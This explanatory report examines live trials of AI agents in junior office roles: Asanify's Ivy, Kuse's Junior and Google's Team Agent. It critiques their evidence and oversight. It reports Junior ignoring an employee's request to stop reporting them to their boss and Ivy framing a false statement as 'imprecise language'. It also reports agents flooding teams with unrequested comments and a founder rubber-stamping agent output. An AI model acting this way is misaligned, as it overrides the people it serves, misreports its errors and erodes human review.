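# AI agents in entry-level professional jobs: what live trials show about performance, access rights and oversight

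## What it means to give an AI agent a job

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a database, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Since 2025, companies, laboratories and journalists have treated such agents as junior staff, giving them a job title, an email address and a list of duties, and putting them to work on personnel questions, sales follow-ups, shopkeeping or software bugs. In a live trial, the agent deals with real people and its actions have real effects, unlike in a simulation, where software or testers stand in for the office.

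No definition of an AI agent is generally accepted. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of 30 agents, defines them by four qualities: autonomy (running with little human oversight), goal complexity (breaking a broad aim into steps), environmental interaction (acting on the world through tools) and generality (handling loose instructions). All four are matters of degree, so the term covers both a program that drafts one email for approval and one that sends fifty overnight.

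### What an agent consists of

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. On its own, it can write a plausible sentence about somebody's leave balance, but it can't look the balance up. To do that, it needs a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model with a name, a description and a list of inputs. For example, Workday, which makes personnel software, gives its agent a tool named `create_a_case` that files a formal support request. The model uses a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads this, runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there with another tool call or an answer. Because the model only produces text, the surrounding software determines which tool calls are carried out, and an employer can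 set limits there.

The model also reads standing instructions at the start of each run. Asanify, a company that sells HR software, made an agent named Ivy a Junior HR Executive on its own team. *We Gave an AI a Real HR Job*, by the company's founder, Sarkar, describes written procedures for every workflow, covering how to look up a leave balance, what to do when a tool fails, and when to hand a case to a human (escalation). New employees pick up much of this by watching colleagues, but Ivy had only the written procedures.

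Instructions, conversation and tool results must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Ivy reached that limit several times in the middle of a task and stopped without an error message. Claude Tag, which places Anthropic's model Claude in channels of the workplace messaging service Slack, has a milder version of the problem. If someone calls on Claude partway through a long discussion, it receives only some of the earlier messages, and Anthropic advises users to restate anything critical.

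To carry information from one session to the next, an agent needs persistent memory, which consists of notes or files that it keeps and rereads. In Claude Tag, these are short notes attached to each channel, plus a set that applies across the whole workspace. Claude saves notes when someone tells it to and also saves some on its own, such as a decision that the channel has made. Anthropic advertises that Claude learns over time, which it does through these notes and access to past conversations. Anthropic warns that notes a few weeks old can describe an owner or a convention that no longer exists, and that long notes crowd out the rest.

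An agent does nothing between runs, so a message, a clock or an event in another system has to start each one. Anthropic's *Set up routines* gives examples of standing work, such as a status report every weekday at nine, a daily check of three channels for news on one topic, and a post whenever a proposed code change passes or fails its tests. Triggers explain some behaviour that looks like personality. Ivy recorded that certain queries needed a follow-up but left them until its next scheduled run, some for days, so Asanify added a rule that any query open for more than 24 hours triggers a message. Claude Tag also pauses, although Constantin (2026) presents it as always present in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*. By default, Claude stops reading a channel's main conversation after about 100 messages without a post of its own, and resumes when somebody mentions it.

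An agent is proactive when it acts without being asked, for example by messaging a colleague or filing a bug. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) compares proactive and reactive modes in Team Agent, an agent that Google researchers and engineers placed in teams at a large technology company. In the reactive mode, a team member tells Team Agent to add a comment to a particular bug. In the proactive mode, it reads a chat among engineers, infers that they have found a bug, and files the report. A daily digest falls somewhere between the two, because somebody once asked for it but nobody requests each issue. More can go wrong when an agent is proactive, because it must judge whether anybody wants a task done as well as work out how to do it. That judgment often depends on habits and tones of voice that no procedure records.

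### One request, step by step

Suppose that an employee writes to an HR agent in Slack to ask how many days of leave remain this year. The details vary by product, but the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The message wakes the agent. In Claude Tag, the software also builds a sandbox, an isolated temporary computer on which the agent can run code and keep working files.
2. The software assembles the text for the model: the standing instructions, the relevant notes from memory, the employee's question and the name of the account that sent it.
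3. The agent identifies the person. This is less trivial than it sounds. Ivy failed to find an employee whose display name in Slack differed slightly from the name in the HR system, and did not try the email address, as a human would have. Asanify then wrote a rule to match people by work email, and the problem disappeared.
4. The model writes a call to the HR system. A ready-made function for this purpose appears in Microsoft's *ESS Workday Scenarios* under the name `EmployeeGetVacationBalance`; it returns the balance of the person who asks. Microsoft favours making such calls under the employee's own sign-in, because the company's usual login checks then apply.
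5. The HR system returns a number, say eleven days. The model turns it into a sentence and the software posts the reply in Slack.
6. The agent records the exchange in its notes if anything remains open, the platform keeps its own transcript, and the run ends. A further question from the employee starts the loop again.

If the HR system returns nothing, or the answer depends on a manager who has not yet approved a request, a well-instructed agent opens a case or passes the question to a human. A mistaken match at the third step is more awkward, because the agent writes a fluent reply containing somebody else's number and the employee may have no reason to doubt it.

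### From chatbot to job holder

A simple HR chatbot could handle part of that exchange. It would wait for a question, answer from a policy document and keep nothing afterwards. A personal assistant can also act, but it does so for one user, with that user's accounts and permissions, and its work goes out under that user's name. The agents in these trials serve a whole team or a stream of customers, often people who had no part in setting them up.

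Anthropic has built both arrangements in Slack. In its earlier Slack app, as Anthropic describes it, each person linked a personal Claude account, every request started a new session, and the app had no memory and did no proactive work. Claude Tag replaced this with one shared identity, one continuing session per discussion thread, shared notes and scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that if three engineers and a product manager are all steering one agent, it is not obvious whose permissions it should use. The agent therefore gets service accounts, which are logins that belong to it and not to any person. Anthropic says Claude Tag can now also use a requester's own calendar or email for a task in a shared channel, once the requester agrees. The same agent can therefore work as a shared colleague for one request and as a personal assistant for the next.

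An agent needs more than its own account to have a job. Ivy's deployment had nearly every element of one: a title, a Slack account and a company email address, administrator access to the HR system, duties, working hours, and the same performance targets as a human hire. Its supervisor was in effect the chief executive, who received every case that touched on resignations, salaries, performance or legal matters. Few other deployments are so complete. Team Agent, for example, joined the team chat as a "teammate" with its own service account, and an administrator on each team chose the folders and documents it could open by default.

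Some of these elements change what the software can do. The account and messaging access determine which systems the agent can reach and whom it can contact, and the duties go into its instructions. The title, hours and targets mostly affect people. Colleagues use the title to judge what to bring to the agent and how much to expect from it. Targets encourage people to compare the agent with a human in the same post, which may or may not be fair to either. The agent could run at any time, but set working hours limit when employees get messages from it. A supervisor matters to both the software and the people around it, correcting the agent's instructions and answering for it when something goes wrong. Customers of such products have adopted the same vocabulary. In The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won’t stop snitching to your boss* (2026), a Japanese chief executive who subscribed to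 an "AI employee" named Junior said "We treat it like a new employee" and described careful onboarding, limits on access and close supervision at first.

The label "AI teammate" can be misleading. Qadri and colleagues cite a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experimental studies on human-AI teams. Nearly half of the studies involved an assistant working with one person, who always started the interaction. Findings from those studies may not apply to an agent that shares a channel with twenty people and posts unprompted.

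### From "AI software engineer" to products in the team chat

AI agents were given job titles before there was much evidence that they could do the jobs. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented its coding agent Devin as the first AI software engineer and a "tireless, skilled teammate", and invited customers to "hire" it. The main measurement in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) came from SWE-bench, a test built from real problem reports in public software projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of the test without help, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. This was a large advance, and later models have done far better, but Devin still resolved only about one problem in seven, and the test did not involve working with colleagues or customers.

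Four months later Lattice, which sells HR software, tried to apply the idea to personnel administration. On 9 July 2024 its chief executive announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way* (Franklin, 2024) that "digital workers" would get official employee records. Customers would onboard and train them and assign them goals, performance metrics, access to systems and a manager. A picture showed a digital worker named Piper on an organisation chart. Technology executives objected that the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees" (Rogelberg, 2024, *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan*). Lattice dropped the plan on 12 July, and Franklin explained that the announcement had raised questions "that have no answers yet".

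The retreat was more about personnel files for agents than about using agents at work. In 2025 agents began to work in actual offices. Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop at its San Francisco headquarters. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up called HurumoAI. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that Ratliff is the only human there and that the two other co-founders are agents with names and email addresses. In a survey that Krass describes, 23% of HR and finance managers said that their company lists AI agents on its org chart.

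By 2026 large vendors were selling the kind of agent that the early trials had put together by hand. On 22 April OpenAI released workspace agents, which a team builds for a recurring task and shares in ChatGPT or Slack. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) have names like job titles, such as Software Reviewer and Third-Party Risk Manager, and a company can require an agent to ask permission before it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet. Workspace agents began as a research preview, switched off by default for large organisations according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, and are now generally available on the business, enterprise and education plans. Junior, an agent from the start-up Kuse, drew wider attention the same month, with access to phone, email, Slack and Zoom, as described in NDTV's *Meet 'Junior', The New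 AI Coworker*.

Claude Tag followed on 23 June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes it as joining Slack "as a team member" and, if the customer turns on its "ambient" setting, flagging news and following up on discussions that have gone quiet. Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026) explicitly compares it to an employee. Yet the product comes without a job title or targets, and most of its duties are whatever people in a channel ask it to do. In early December 2026 Anthropic still labelled it a public beta, with features subject to change.

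### What each kind of evidence can show

Announcements like these describe what a product is supposed to do. Trials are needed to show how an agent performs in a job, and different kinds of trial can establish different things. A company's own report comes from the people who saw the most, including the exact wording of the agent's instructions, but those people choose what to publish and may have something to sell. Sarkar's account of Ivy, for example, ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Interviews reveal problems that usage logs don't record, such as the morning that several developers lost to an agent's mistaken comments. However, Qadri and colleagues picked their 17 interviewees for variety, so the share who complained is a poor guide to how common complaints are among users in general. A trial that runs for months gives small errors time to accumulate and customers time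 to learn an agent's weaknesses, but it is usually a single case, and its operators tend to change the model or the instructions along the way. In a stress trial, people try to make the agent fail, and one success proves that the failure is possible without showing how often it would happen in normal use. Simulations can repeat a task with a known right answer hundreds of times, which makes them the best source for error rates but a poor one for how colleagues react. Only a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who works with the agent or who believes that an agent did the work, can separate the effect of that one change from other differences between people and offices, and it can do so only for the task and period that the experimenters chose.

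## Companies reporting on their own AI employees: Ivy and Junior

A company that tries out an AI employee on its own staff has no duty to publish the results, and some don't. *Koch Tests HappyRobot AI Agents for Recruiting and HR Support* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how Koch, an American conglomerate, is testing agents that screen candidates and answer routine questions from employees. Koch had reported no performance data when the article appeared in November. Asanify published figures for Ivy, its Junior HR Executive, and a list of what went wrong, so its report is worth reading closely even though it covers only seven days at one firm. Kuse, the start-up that makes an agent called Junior, has made larger claims with less detail.

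### Ivy's first week

Sarkar's reason for the trial was that a firm should not build an HR agent for others if it would not trust one with its own HR. Ivy therefore got the same access and targets as a human hire. All staff knew from the first day that Ivy was an AI. The staff was probably small. IndiaAI's *Asanify*, an undated profile on an Indian government portal, gives the headcount as ten.

Ivy ran on written procedures, a memory, and a set of values and guardrails, which Sarkar calls its three layers. The procedures were specific, and one limited Ivy to three direct messages per employee per day. The memory had a short-term part for the run in progress, and files lasting days and weeks that recorded whom Ivy had spoken to, what remained open, what it had learned from corrections and what individual employees preferred. If somebody mentioned that they would work from home on Friday,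 Ivy was supposed to have that on record when Friday came.

The values came from Asanify's list for its staff. "Initiate like an owner" meant acting without being asked, and Ivy posted a birthday wish within an hour of noticing that everyone had missed the day. "Probity" meant never giving one employee another's data. The same layer held fixed rules that sent sensitive cases, such as resignations, straight to Sarkar. It is unclear from the account whether separate software enforced those rules or whether the model had to interpret them as text, as it did the values. The difference matters because a filter for the word "resign" would miss an employee who only hints at leaving, whereas a model might catch such hints inconsistently.

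Sarkar considers the layered design the experiment's most important decision. That may be right, but the account does not describe a run with any of the layers removed, and Asanify is turning the same three layers into a product.

In seven days, Ivy had more than 100 interactions with employees over Slack, email and the HR platform, including questions about leave, attendance and policy, help with the platform, birthday wishes and follow-ups with new hires. It responded in about five minutes on average. It correctly flagged all seven escalations, and Asanify reported no data privacy breaches. The daily resolution rate, the share of requests the agent settles without a human finishing them, ranged from 33% to 100%.

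Sarkar doesn't report Ivy's targets or whether Ivy met them, and doesn't name the underlying model, so nobody else could repeat the trial. The largest omission is the number of correct answers. If Ivy had told an employee the wrong leave balance within five minutes and nobody had noticed, the exchange would have counted as a fast response and probably as a resolved request.

### What went wrong

Four of the seven failures Sarkar lists are errors in Ivy's work. In one, Ivy correctly congratulated an employee on their birthday, then posted a work anniversary message for the same person when it was not their anniversary. Ivy had access to the joining date but had not checked it. When somebody pointed out the error, Ivy apologised for "imprecise language" rather than for making a false statement.

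A premature anniversary message does little harm, but the same behaviour would be serious if it involved the end of a probation period or a notice deadline. It could also spoil the agent's memory, because Ivy was meant to retain what it learned from corrections, and a note about careful phrasing would not prevent another wrong date. Sarkar's remedy is to add a verification step to the procedures, because a language model does not reliably compare records unless a rule requires it.

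Ivy failed to match an employee whose Slack name differed from the name in the HR system, which led Sarkar to conclude more generally that the agent did best under the kind of micromanagement that human staff resent. A rule to search by work email fixed the problem, which suggests that such faults can be corrected once someone has found them. But a new human colleague would try the email address without being told to, whereas Asanify had to foresee each such problem or wait for Ivy to fail.

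Sarkar compares an agent's unannounced stops at the context limit to burnout. A person waiting for an answer can't tell whether the agent has stopped or is just slow. Some abandoned requests may also be missing from the company's statistics unless it keeps a list of open requests that doesn't depend on the agent.

Ivy also noted some queries as needing a follow-up and then left them for days. These delays are hard to reconcile with an average response time of five minutes, unless that average measures the time to a first reply. Employees presumably care more about when the matter is settled. Asanify compares the five minutes with an industry range of 4 to 24 hours and advertises a fiftyfold improvement over the lower end. The arithmetic is roughly correct (240 minutes divided by 5 is 48), but Asanify gives no source for the range. A figure for HR helpdesks in general is also a poor benchmark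 for a small office where, by Sarkar's own account, the answer to half of the unusual cases before the trial was to ask the founder.

The other problems on the list concern the people and systems around Ivy. One employee deliberately asked for a colleague's leave data, and Ivy refused and escalated the request. Sarkar lists this success as a problem because it raised the question of whose identity and permissions Ivy was using, and because an agent with the wrong permissions could post private data to a whole channel within seconds. Employees also began to treat Ivy as a person, although they knew it was software. They thanked it, apologised to it for late replies, and one asked which pronouns it preferred. Sarkar sees this as something to design for. It may also have affected the results, since people being polite to a new colleague might overlook small mistakes. Researchers have since run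 randomised experiments on whether a human name makes reviewers less careful.

The last entry is the swing in the resolution rate, which Sarkar attributes to Asanify's systems. Assessing that claim and the two perfect scores requires some arithmetic.

### How much seven out of seven can establish

Suppose Ivy handles each escalation correctly with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting all seven right in a week is then *p*⁷. This is 48% if *p* is 90%, and still 21% if *p* is 80%, which means Ivy gets one sensitive case in five wrong on average.

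The lowest value of *p* reasonably consistent with the result is about 65%, the solution to *p*⁷ = 5%. Seven successes out of seven are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that mishandles about one sensitive case in three. (A two-sided interval, which many statisticians would prefer, reaches down to 59%.) To rule out a true rate below 95% in the same way, Ivy would need 59 correct escalations in a row, which would take a little over eight weeks at seven a week.

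The same reasoning applies to the privacy record. If each interaction has a probability *q* of causing a breach, the chance of 100 interactions without one is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *q* of about 3%. At that rate, 100 interactions a week would lead to roughly 150 breaches a year. Ivy's rate was very likely lower, but one week without a breach isn't enough to show that.

A hundred also overstates the number of opportunities for a breach, because a birthday wish offers little chance to leak anything. Asanify labels the result "actively tested", but Sarkar describes only one deliberate attempt. With one trial, the same formula gives an upper limit of 95%, so that refusal rules out very little. Ruling out more would take repeated attempts of different kinds, such as an employee claiming to be a manager or asking for the data one harmless piece at a time.

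A more basic problem with "7 of 7" is that it could mean either that Ivy escalated seven cases and all of them deserved it, or that seven cases deserved escalation and Ivy caught them all. The second matters more for an HR department, because a needless escalation takes a minute of the founder's time, while a missed one may leave a complaint or a resignation unanswered. For example, if an employee asked how much notice the contract requires, Ivy could answer quickly and correctly from the policy document without anyone learning that the employee was about to leave.

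To support the second claim, someone would have to read the conversations that Ivy did not escalate and mark those it should have. Sarkar mentions no such review. If a reviewer found three missed cases among those ninety-odd conversations, Ivy would have escalated seven of the ten that needed it, even though all seven of its escalations were correct. One person could probably have read all the conversations in a day.

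### Separating competence from access

Sarkar says that on the days when Ivy resolved most requests, employees were asking about leave balances, policies and how to use the platform. On the poor days, their requests required a portal Ivy couldn't enter, an approval from a manager who hadn't responded, or information that wasn't in any system it could access. Sarkar concludes that the resolution rate measured the gap between what people asked for and what Ivy had access to, rather than Ivy's competence.

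This is plausible, but chance could also explain a good part of the swing. A hundred interactions over seven days is about 14 a day, and many of those were greetings or follow-ups that nobody had requested. Suppose Ivy received six real requests a day and had a steady 70% chance of settling each. It would have at least one day at 33% or lower in about 40% of weeks, and at least one perfect day in nearly 60%. Nobody outside Asanify can tell how much of the swing needs another explanation without knowing how many requests each daily percentage is based on.

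Asanify could have tested its explanation by sorting the requests. For each one, a reviewer asks whether Ivy had the access needed to settle it, ideally before seeing how Ivy dealt with it. If it had, the correct outcome is a correct answer. If it hadn't, the correct outcome is to pass the request promptly to someone who can settle it. Two invented days show what this would reveal:

| | Day A | Day B |
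|---|---|---|
| Requests Ivy had the access to settle | 9 | 3 |
| Of these, settled correctly | 9 | 3 |
| Requests Ivy lacked the access to settle | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, passed on promptly | 1 | 4 |
| Of these, left waiting | 0 | 2 |
| Resolution rate | 90% | 33% |

Ivy settles every request its permissions allow on both days, so the fall in its resolution rate from 90% to 33% comes entirely from the change in the mix of requests. But Ivy also leaves two requests waiting on Day B, a real fault, and these count the same in the resolution rate as the four it handled properly. Wider permissions would raise the rate without fixing that fault. If Ivy had settled only one of the three requests its permissions allowed, wider permissions would have been the wrong remedy altogether.

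Sarkar proposes nearly the same idea, that companies ask whether the agent took "the correct next action given its constraints". This is a better measure than the resolution rate, but the account gives no score on it. Several of the reported failures also suggest that systems alone were not to blame. Ivy had administrator access to the HR platform when it failed to find the employee with the mismatched name, and the stops at the context limit were also unrelated to permissions.

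Some cases would be hard to sort. When a request needs a manager's approval, the delay is outside Ivy's control on the first day, but it is at least partly due to Ivy by the third day if Ivy has not reminded the manager.

### Compared with whom?

Asanify had no human doing the same work as Ivy under the same conditions. A fair comparison would need one who also had Ivy's written procedures. Sarkar says the largest productivity gain came from writing the documentation, which new human hires now use too. A company could get that gain without deploying any AI, so the agent's contribution is only what it adds once the documentation exists.

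In a workable design, the company would send each incoming request at random to Ivy or to a junior employee with the same documents and access. Someone who didn't know who had answered would then grade the replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% correct answers, the company would need about 200 requests for each. That is a month of traffic at Ivy's pace, if every interaction counts as a request.

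Asanify also doesn't report employee satisfaction, which can fall even as speed improves. Fortune (2024) reported that satisfaction with IBM's HR department plummeted when the company first introduced its HR assistant, AskHR. The department changed its approach after listening to employees, and its score later rose well above its pre-rollout level. By then AskHR was handling 94% of inquiries. A seven-day trial, with staff curious about the new AI agent, would probably end before a drop like IBM's could appear.

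Asanify also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it is developing agents with named roles, persistent memory and configurable guardrails for its customers' organisation charts. This makes the failures it admits more credible than the successes it reports. The failures are not entirely free of that interest either, since most have remedies that resemble features of the planned product, such as explicit triggers, better memory or stricter guardrails.

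Sarkar called the first week Phase 1 and promised Phase 2 results soon, but Asanify does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The company's later marketing is more cautious about payroll, a related task. Its *AI News Digest, June 4* answers "Not fully" to the question of whether an agent can run HR payroll on its own, and recommends Asanify's platform for an "approval-first" model. Payroll was not among the duties Sarkar reported for Ivy, so this is not a retraction. A longer trial with accuracy figures would have supported either position better.

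### Junior, a colleague by subscription

Ivy was too slow to chase unanswered queries, whereas Junior has drawn complaints for chasing too much. Kuse unveiled Junior on 13 March 2026 at $2,000 a month and aims it at start-ups and small businesses with 5 to 50 people. Junior has its own accounts and phone number, and runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that control computer systems with little human guidance.

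Junior covers the duties of several entry-level jobs, according to a Bloomberg report that The Star carried in April. It drafts marketing campaigns, updates the customer database, monitors inboxes, tracks deadlines across departments and writes reports. It also scans internal messages for work that nobody is doing and reminds people to do it. One Monday it began sending Slack messages at 5:47 a.m. because three sales proposals had gone out the week before and no one on the team had scheduled a follow-up.

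Bloomberg noted that $24,000 a year is more than many entry-level workers earn. The fee is only loosely comparable to a salary, though, because it pays for computing. According to AWS Marketplace, where Kuse also sells the product, customers buy a monthly budget of credits that Junior uses up as it works. They must buy more if the credits run out early, so a busy month can cost more than a quiet one. The standard contract allows up to five Juniors at once.

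The chief executives of two early customers spoke to Bloomberg. At Bota, a ten-person start-up in San Francisco, Junior contributes to product development and writes to users about custom updates that came up in earlier sales calls. Ruming Zhen, Bota's co-founder, described it as "a very extroverted, 24x7 worker" and said the team was moving much faster. OPTI, the Japanese tax technology company that compared Junior to a new employee, uses it to research tax, monitor regulations and prepare tasks for staff to carry out. Neither chief executive gave a figure, and Bloomberg quoted none of the employees who receive the reminders at those firms.

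The best evidence of how employees react to Junior's follow-ups comes from Kuse itself, which has about 20 human staff. Junior turns any idea raised on Slack there into a task, assigns it and schedules it. It reminds people repeatedly and tells their manager if they don't respond. One employee asked it to be less intense and not to "tell on me to the boss", but The Star reports that Junior ignored the request. The staff eventually created a Slack channel that the agents can't enter.

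Xiankun Wu, Kuse's founder, gave a milder version of this in an essay told to Business Insider (Lee (2026), in *I'm a Chinese CEO who jumped on the OpenClaw hype*). He said that if he shared a random link, a human colleague might look at it and say nothing, while the agent would call it crucial and propose four things to do about it, even though the company already had a thousand other things to do. Wu said the constant supply of tasks can be overwhelming, particularly in East Asian work culture, where people feel they must solve every problem before they rest. The sales text on AWS Marketplace presents the humans-only channel as a product highlight and as evidence that Junior pushes people "harder than any human manager".

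It is unclear whether the pushing is useful, but Kuse could easily test this by having Junior identify every overdue follow-up as usual and withholding a random half of the reminders. If people followed up on nearly as many proposals without a reminder, most of the messages would be unnecessary. If they followed up on far fewer, Kuse could measure the benefit and weigh it against the irritation. A test of reports to managers would have to run longer, because employees might stop sharing half-formed ideas on Slack once each idea becomes an assignment.

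Kuse's experience also puts Ivy's clean privacy record in context. When the company connected OpenClaw to its data in January 2026, the agent would share everything, including financial data, with anyone who asked, because it was designed to assist one person. Kuse then rebuilt the system to account for each employee's role and what that person may know. Wu told Lee that the agent now withholds information from unauthorised people. No outside test of this claim seems to exist.

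### What rests on Kuse's word

Several of the most striking claims about Junior come only from the company. Kuse says that Junior manages 80% of its internal communications, has written 80% of its code and initiates nearly half of its sales calls. Wu estimates that AI employees can do 60% to 70% of work. None of these figures comes with a definition. If "80% of communications" is a share of messages, an agent could reach it by posting four reminders for every human message, without improving how the company runs. The share of sales calls that Junior initiates does not measure how many of those calls ended in a sale.

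Customer numbers show that demand has grown. In April, Kuse had 26 paying customers and a waiting list of more than 2,000 companies, and it required a $500 deposit for a demonstration. *'I thought I was in control'* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that by December more than 200 companies in over 15 countries were using Junior. It is unknown how many have kept it for more than a few months or use it for anything important. AWS Marketplace has no customer reviews of the product and states that it does not vouch for sellers' descriptions. Around June, *Junior AI Reviews*, the product's listing on the software review site G2, also had the seller's description but no reviews.

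Junior's AWS Marketplace listing describes it as "indistinguishable from a remote colleague" to a new hire or an outside partner. This would be troubling if true, because a business partner who took Junior for a person would have no reason to test or correct it. When Asanify told its whole staff what Ivy was, employees responded by doing both.

Kuse's *AI Employees*, a guide for buyers, sensibly recommends deciding what the agent may do without approval, then comparing the output of its first few runs with the manual process and measuring the time saved. Following this advice would help settle the questions above, but neither Kuse nor any of its customers appears to have published such a comparison for Junior.

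The effect on entry-level jobs is also unclear. Wu says Kuse did not build Junior to replace workers, but The Star reports that it is taking over more of the tasks that junior staff at Kuse used to handle, including sorting customer support requests, basic analysis and coordination. The company says this frees people for higher-level work. Kuse has not given the number of junior hires before and after it introduced Junior, which would be more informative than either description.

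### Approval by people who are tired

Junior's main safeguard is human approval. Kuse runs the agent in an isolated cloud environment and requires sign-off for sensitive actions, such as sending messages outside the company. Bota is stricter and has a human approve every action, including posts on X and code submissions. This probably prevents many mistakes, but it also means that Bota's satisfaction with Junior doesn't show how the agent would perform without an attentive reviewer.

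Kuse's staff were already having trouble keeping track of Junior's work in the spring. Wu told Bloomberg that Junior had begun to onboard users "in languages we don't understand at all", and called it very scary. Either someone was approving messages they could not read without a translation, or the rule about outside messages had a large exception.

At a conference in Macau on 2 December, Ganglani reports, Wu described delegating a great many tasks to AI agents, becoming "very tired of reviewing" the results, and then simply pressing OK. "I thought I was in control," the founder said, and likened companies that adopt agents to a monkey walking around with a gun. When the company had its AI write notes on the employees, the notes described Wu as the "bottleneck of this company".

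The notes may have been accurate in a narrow sense. If agents produce 200 items a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them takes six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day. Any further increase in output leads to a queue or less careful checking. Wu's admission concerns one founder and includes no count of errors that got through, but Wu has the strongest commercial reason to say that the approvals work. While the practice Wu admitted to continued, Kuse's records could have shown a human sign-off on work that no human had read.

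## An interview study of an AI teammate in more than 20 Google teams

Asanify and Kuse each reported on an agent of the kind they sell. The study of Team Agent, which joined teams' chats as a "teammate", was more independent. Three researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 people who worked with it, and Qadri and colleagues published the results in September 2026. Their paper doesn't name the company, but all the authors, who include the agent's developers, work at Google.

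Over five months, Team Agent worked in more than 20 teams of researchers, product staff and technical support workers. It wrote over 11,000 of the roughly 41,000 messages in its conversations, slightly more than a quarter. Across 20 teams, that averages about five messages per team per working day, enough for colleagues to learn how it usually behaved.

### Seventeen users and no scores

The interviews took place in June and July 2026 and lasted 45 minutes on average. Eleven participants were software engineers, three were program managers, two were research scientists and one was a product manager. They came from 11 teams, and the researchers looked for both admirers and critics of the agent. All the teams had adopted it, so the study includes no one from a team that turned it down. The paper also describes employees at the company as already invested in experimenting with the latest AI,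 so staff elsewhere, such as at an accountancy firm, might have been less tolerant of the agent's shortcomings.

Some of the authors are developers, but this is less worrying because they did not handle the interviews. They saw only the final findings and anonymised quotes, then reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical details. Google does have a commercial interest in the subject. On 8 October, as Sood reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (2026), the company introduced a Gemini agent that carries out multi-step tasks across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365, so far only for enterprise customers in a private preview. But the interviews are too unflattering to be good marketing material.

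A larger limitation is that nobody measured how well Team Agent worked. Qadri and colleagues used it as a "technology probe", a working system that researchers introduce to see how people react. They did not count how many of the 11,000 responses were correct, or compare teams that had the agent with similar teams without it.

Opinions may also have been changing. Eight of the 17 interviewees had used Team Agent for a month or less, four of them for only a week, and they might have answered differently after five months. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how opinions can change with use. The study put an agent that spoke without being asked into 17 teams of undergraduates, who met it in weekly chats of about ten minutes. Some teams got a version that challenged quick agreement, and others got one that drew in quieter members. Students' ratings of the agent's helpfulness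 were more closely related to what it had done in that session than to what they had thought of AI beforehand. Teams with the inclusive version began with a lower opinion of how well they worked together than the other teams, and ended with a higher one, yet they rated their agent less helpful throughout. The change in how teams rated their teamwork is a tentative finding, because it rests on three survey questions and four usable sessions.

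### Asked and unasked

Qadri and colleagues list what the developers designed the agent to do in both modes. Besides filing and commenting on bugs, its work included the following:

| Area | When somebody asked | Unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Send the background documents and last week's action items ten minutes before the start | Infer from the chat that the team needs a meeting, and schedule it |
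| Chat | Summarise what a person missed while away | Suggest that a conversation move elsewhere when it drifts off course |
| Documents | Look up the steps for deploying a project | Turn a brainstorming discussion into a project document |
| Project records | Write documentation from a debugging session | Warn when a design departs from the team's earlier decisions |

The AI teammate also coached people and could message them privately about their tone if something they wrote seemed harsh. The developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that colleagues would treat it as more than a tool, and it could react to messages with emojis.

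Most of the failures participants described started with tasks the agent took on without being asked, where it also had to judge whether anyone wanted the work done.

### Old drafts, unwanted documents and cheerful arguments

A team's shared folder is full of documents that nobody relies on any more, such as speculative notes and drafts that have since been replaced. Colleagues know which ones these are, mostly because they were there. Team Agent treated every file as equally current. It cited stale notes in live discussions as if they were, in one participant's words, "the law of the land". When two versions of a document differed because the team had revised its plan, it reported a contradiction.

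The agent went through existing documents and added comments that one thing needed an update, another was wrong and a third didn't match something else. The comments sent notifications, and the developers lost the next morning dealing with them instead of doing their own work. A language model can write dozens of such comments in minutes, but each reader then has to open the document, remember its history and work out that the comment is mistaken. A new human colleague who found the same apparent contradictions would probably have asked somebody about them long before reaching the end of the folder.

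Timing alone would not have solved this, because overnight work is convenient only if people can leave it until they want it. In a study of 30 students and professionals, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found that willingness to accept unrequested help was 26.7% when correct help competed with a task in progress, and 97.8% when the agent worked while people slept, even if they would have to revise the output the next morning. Team Agent's comments were also waiting in the morning, but they arrived as notifications that people had to attend to.

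Other interventions produced clutter. When a team was thinking aloud, the agent sometimes wrote up the discussion as a project document, and one participant described many such documents that nobody had opened. It tagged one team's vice president, who had no role in the daily work of fixing bugs, in 16 engineering bugs. It also posted a link to a poster before its maker was ready to show it.

In conversation, the agent had trouble telling disagreement from conflict. One participant recalled that colleagues were adding points of view to a chat discussion, which was going fine, when Team Agent offered to arrange a meeting between them. Another pointed out that such an offer creates a "social obligation", because someone then has to decline a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted. The agent also took a sarcastic joke literally and privately objected to its language and mood. Its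 emoji reactions caused confusion because people used reactions to show that they had seen or dealt with a message, and nobody knew what the agent's reactions meant.

Some of these faults look as easy to correct as Ivy's failure to match names. An employer could forbid the agent to create documents without a request, limit its daily comments, or stop it from tagging executives. It is much harder to write a rule that separates a good argument from a quarrel. When the agent made cascading edits in a shared document, people also had no easy way to isolate and reverse them, because the software's designers had assumed that all editors were human.

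### The lost design document and other successes

The participant who described the lost morning also called Team Agent a "lifesaver". People used the agent for a lot of background work, such as keeping track of changing project information, handling administrative chores and spotting connections between related projects. An assistant that does this work could save someone hours and still occasionally waste a morning for the whole team.

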